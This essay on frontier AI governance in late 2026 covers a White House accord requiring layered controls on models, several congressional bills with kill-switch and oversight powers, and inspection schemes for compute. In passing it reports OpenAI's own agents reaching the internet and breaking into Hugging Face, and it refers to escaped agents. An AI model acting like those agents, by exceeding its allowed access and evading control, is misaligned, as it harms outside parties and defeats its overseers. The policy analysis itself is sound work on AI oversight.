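President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord asks companies that train or deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

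1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

As written, this goes further than SB 53. It covers training as well as release, and it would bring outside evaluators into xAI, which has participated less in such arrangements than the other labs. But it creates no legal duty and gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a model. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", and that Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

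Two weeks earlier, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups had made the main objection in a letter to Senate leaders, writing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for mandatory standards set by the government and for independent audits before both internal and external deployment. The accord meets part of the request for audits but does not use the word "mandatory".

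A voluntary promise is still useful if somebody checks it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If a signatory to the accord has no auditor in January, everyone will see that it did not keep its promise. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditors are any good, because the accord does not set a standard for them or require them to publish.

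The administration can stop a model, since it used export controls against Anthropic earlier in 2026. Official tests appear to have had little influence on that decision, which is a good argument for writing the power into a proper law.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026, but members had put forward three serious proposals. According to Hashim and colleagues, the proposals share a structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

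| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside each company |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government-set safety standards |
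| Republican backing | None formally | None | Maloy |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows in detail how such a bill would work. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill defined a frontier model by the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations, including those used for later substantial changes. It required reports before deployment and reports on the risks of internal use, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Secretary could also order a company to suspend a model's use, even inside the lab, but *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for doing little to set up the office that would enforce this. The July version also stopped states from passing new laws on the same subjects, but the revised version does not.

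A daily fine changes a lab's reasoning more than California's single fine does. OpenAI staff first saw agents reach the internet roughly eight weeks before the company discovered the attack, and daily fines for a violation of that length could have totaled about $56 million.

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, would require licences for advanced models. A licence puts the burden on the company, which can't release a model until the regulator agrees. Licensing gives the public the most protection against a bad release, but it also does the most harm when the regulator is slow. If the licence covers only release, the company can still use the model to help build its successor while it waits for approval.

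The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of progress. Under it, CAISI, the government's small testing centre, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on inputs such as compute. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people, so Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI under the act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

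Other bills each address one part of the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to keep a working way to shut down their systems (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*). It would also let the government order a shutdown (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how much AI research AI systems do by themselves (Office of Rep. Whitesides). That bill imposes no limits, so it should be easier to pass, and its findings would help set sensible limits for the SAFE AI Act.

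Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress starts in January 2027, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes two professors who disagree about whether AI rules will become law. Steven Cohen of Columbia expects Trump to veto any AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Shobita Parthasarathy of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the results of inaction and may cooperate, though one Republican sponsor is weak evidence for this view.

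### Amodei's outline and the draft before it

Amodei's November essay lists five principles for a federal law. Apart from the waiting period, they would work roughly as follows:

- A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or starts using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside testers they license, test every frontier model. The government can block releases, training and internal use.
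- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- The law limits how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. These positions make it harder to dismiss the outline as a rule that serves incumbents, since Anthropic would be giving up two protections that companies usually ask for in return for regulation.

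The outline differs considerably from a draft bill that Anthropic circulated only weeks earlier. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that this was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. Anthropic said after the criticism that it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

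The main problem was the word "imminent". A hypothetical model with a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage at some point in the next year has an expected loss of $5 billion, but its risk on any single day does not look imminent, so a court might have let it run. The November outline instead lets the government act on an "unacceptable risk to the public", through a well-defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. That standard covers the example, but the outline does not define how much risk is acceptable. Congress would have to set that threshold, or have a regulator set it, before the power had much effect.

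### Whether the rules would arrive in time

Even a well-designed rule can take effect too late. The table compares the delay between each rule's adoption and its taking effect with the 61 days between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It also compares the delay with growth in the length of tasks that models can manage, at the older rate of 3.3-fold a year and the newer rate of tenfold a year.

| Rule | Wait | In 61-day intervals | Growth, older rate | Growth, newer rate |
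|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, deadline for auditors | 93 days | 1.5 | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| SB 53 | 94 days | 1.5 | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| EU AI Act, duties | 12 months | 6 | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| SAFE AI Act, most measures | 18 months | 9 | 6-fold | 32-fold |
| EU AI Act, enforcement | 24 months | 12 | 11-fold | 100-fold |

Many generations take longer than sixty-one days. But even at six months per generation, the SAFE AI Act's main measures would take effect three generations after the law passed. If Congress passed it on the first day of the new session, the measures would take effect in July 2028. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing at its recent rate, it would have grown eightfold by then.

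The 18-month delay weakens some duties more than others. Incident reporting will be worth having in 2028 whatever models can do by then, but a limit on automated AI research may not be, because Anthropic has already told investors that it may imminently reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem, though the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. A better draft would start the simplest duties, such as logging internal use and reporting incidents, at once and give the new regulator 18 months to write the technical standards.

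These waits begin only when a law passes. Congress can draft a bill quickly, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports seven weeks between the June discussion draft and the first FRONTIER Act. Passing a bill takes longer. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Making rules faster

A legislature can leave the details to an agency, which can usually change them faster. EU law lets the Commission adjust the compute threshold without new legislation. In California, a state department will review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes, so the legislature would still have to pass them. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set limits on growth. The risk is that the agency is weak, as CAISI is now, or that politicians pressure it. A future administration could set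 the limits so high that they had no effect.

A law could include automatic triggers, which take effect without anyone having to make a decision. It could require new tests whenever a lab's effective compute had grown fourfold, as Anthropic's policy once did, or block a release until the tests were finished. But a trigger responds only to the quantity it measures, and a lab can learn to stay just under the threshold. The default when the government is late also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each frontier model before release, but developers may go ahead if it misses a deadline. Under such a rule, evaluations would hold back releases only if the agency had the capacity to complete them on time.

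Suppose five labs each release a model every 61 days, and CAISI has one team that needs 45 days per model (an invented figure). The labs produce about 30 models a year and the team can test eight. If labs may release a model when its test is late, 22 models a year go untested. If they must wait for the test, the backlog grows by 22 models a year and the testing rule becomes a near-freeze on releases that nobody voted for. Four teams could test all 30 models. The rule for late tests therefore matters much less if Congress pays for enough testers, though making labs wait gives them a reason to support that budget, while letting them release untested models gives them a reason to oppose it.

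Review dates force lawmakers to reconsider a law. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a Senate bill whose testing programme would start within 90 days of enactment and end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A review date would have helped with the Delaney Clause, which stayed in force for decades after the science had changed. But seven years is 42 of the intervals in the table, far too long for the rules to stay current, and opponents could end the programme just by blocking the renewal vote. A law could avoid this by keeping the duties in force permanently and setting review dates only for the numbers.

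Emergency powers are the fastest tool, and they let an official act on a danger nobody foresaw. For the same reason, they are the easiest to misuse against a company the government dislikes. A short time limit, a written reason and quick court review would reduce that risk without slowing the first response much.

### Agreements between states

No national law binds labs in another country. Amodei applauds the White House for taking steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China, announced around a Chinese state visit to Washington in September 2026. A hotline can stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. But it places no limits on labs, and governments can use it to share only what they know. In July, OpenAI took about a week after the break-in at Hugging Face to work out that its own agents were responsible, so nobody could have used a hotline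 to report the cause during the attack. A hotline would work better alongside domestic laws that made labs report quickly.

China is also writing rules. Its economic planning agency said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Neither the announcement nor the essay commits Chinese labs to a slower pace. But if both countries' laws required labs to log internal use and report incidents, the two governments would have comparable records to exchange. That is a more modest goal than a joint limit on the pace of AI development, and it would help prepare for one.

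A joint speed limit would need verification, and people often cite nuclear arms control as proof that rivals can manage it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data on where the weapons were. The two countries did this for years despite distrusting each other. But inspection can be fragile. Visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

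Part of that experience carries over to compute. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and cooling, and inspectors could count chips much as they counted missiles. Suppose a country declares 200 data centres and inspectors visit 18 at random each year. If one site breaks the rules, the inspectors have a 9% chance of visiting it that year. If ten sites do, the inspectors have a 62% chance of visiting at least one of them.

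Inspectors can recognise a missile by sight, but even in the right building they could not tell by looking whether a rack of chips was serving customers or training a forbidden model. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, since the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. The 1972 convention that bans them has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. Compute inspectors would need trustworthy records of what the chips had done. These would be something like the compute allocation disclosures proposed for American labs, but they would have to be reliable even if a government controls the building and wants to cheat.

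Speed also makes the task harder. Building a missile force takes years, so a few visits a year could catch a serious breach before it changed the balance of power. But a lab can move chips from customers to research within hours and finish an important training run in three months. Nuclear inspectors handle a similar problem at civilian plants with cameras that record between visits, and with seals. An agreement on compute would need an equivalent inside the data centre, and the two governments would have to be confident that it wouldn't leak the secrets of the models running there. They could test it at a single data centre in each country without first agreeing to any slowdown.
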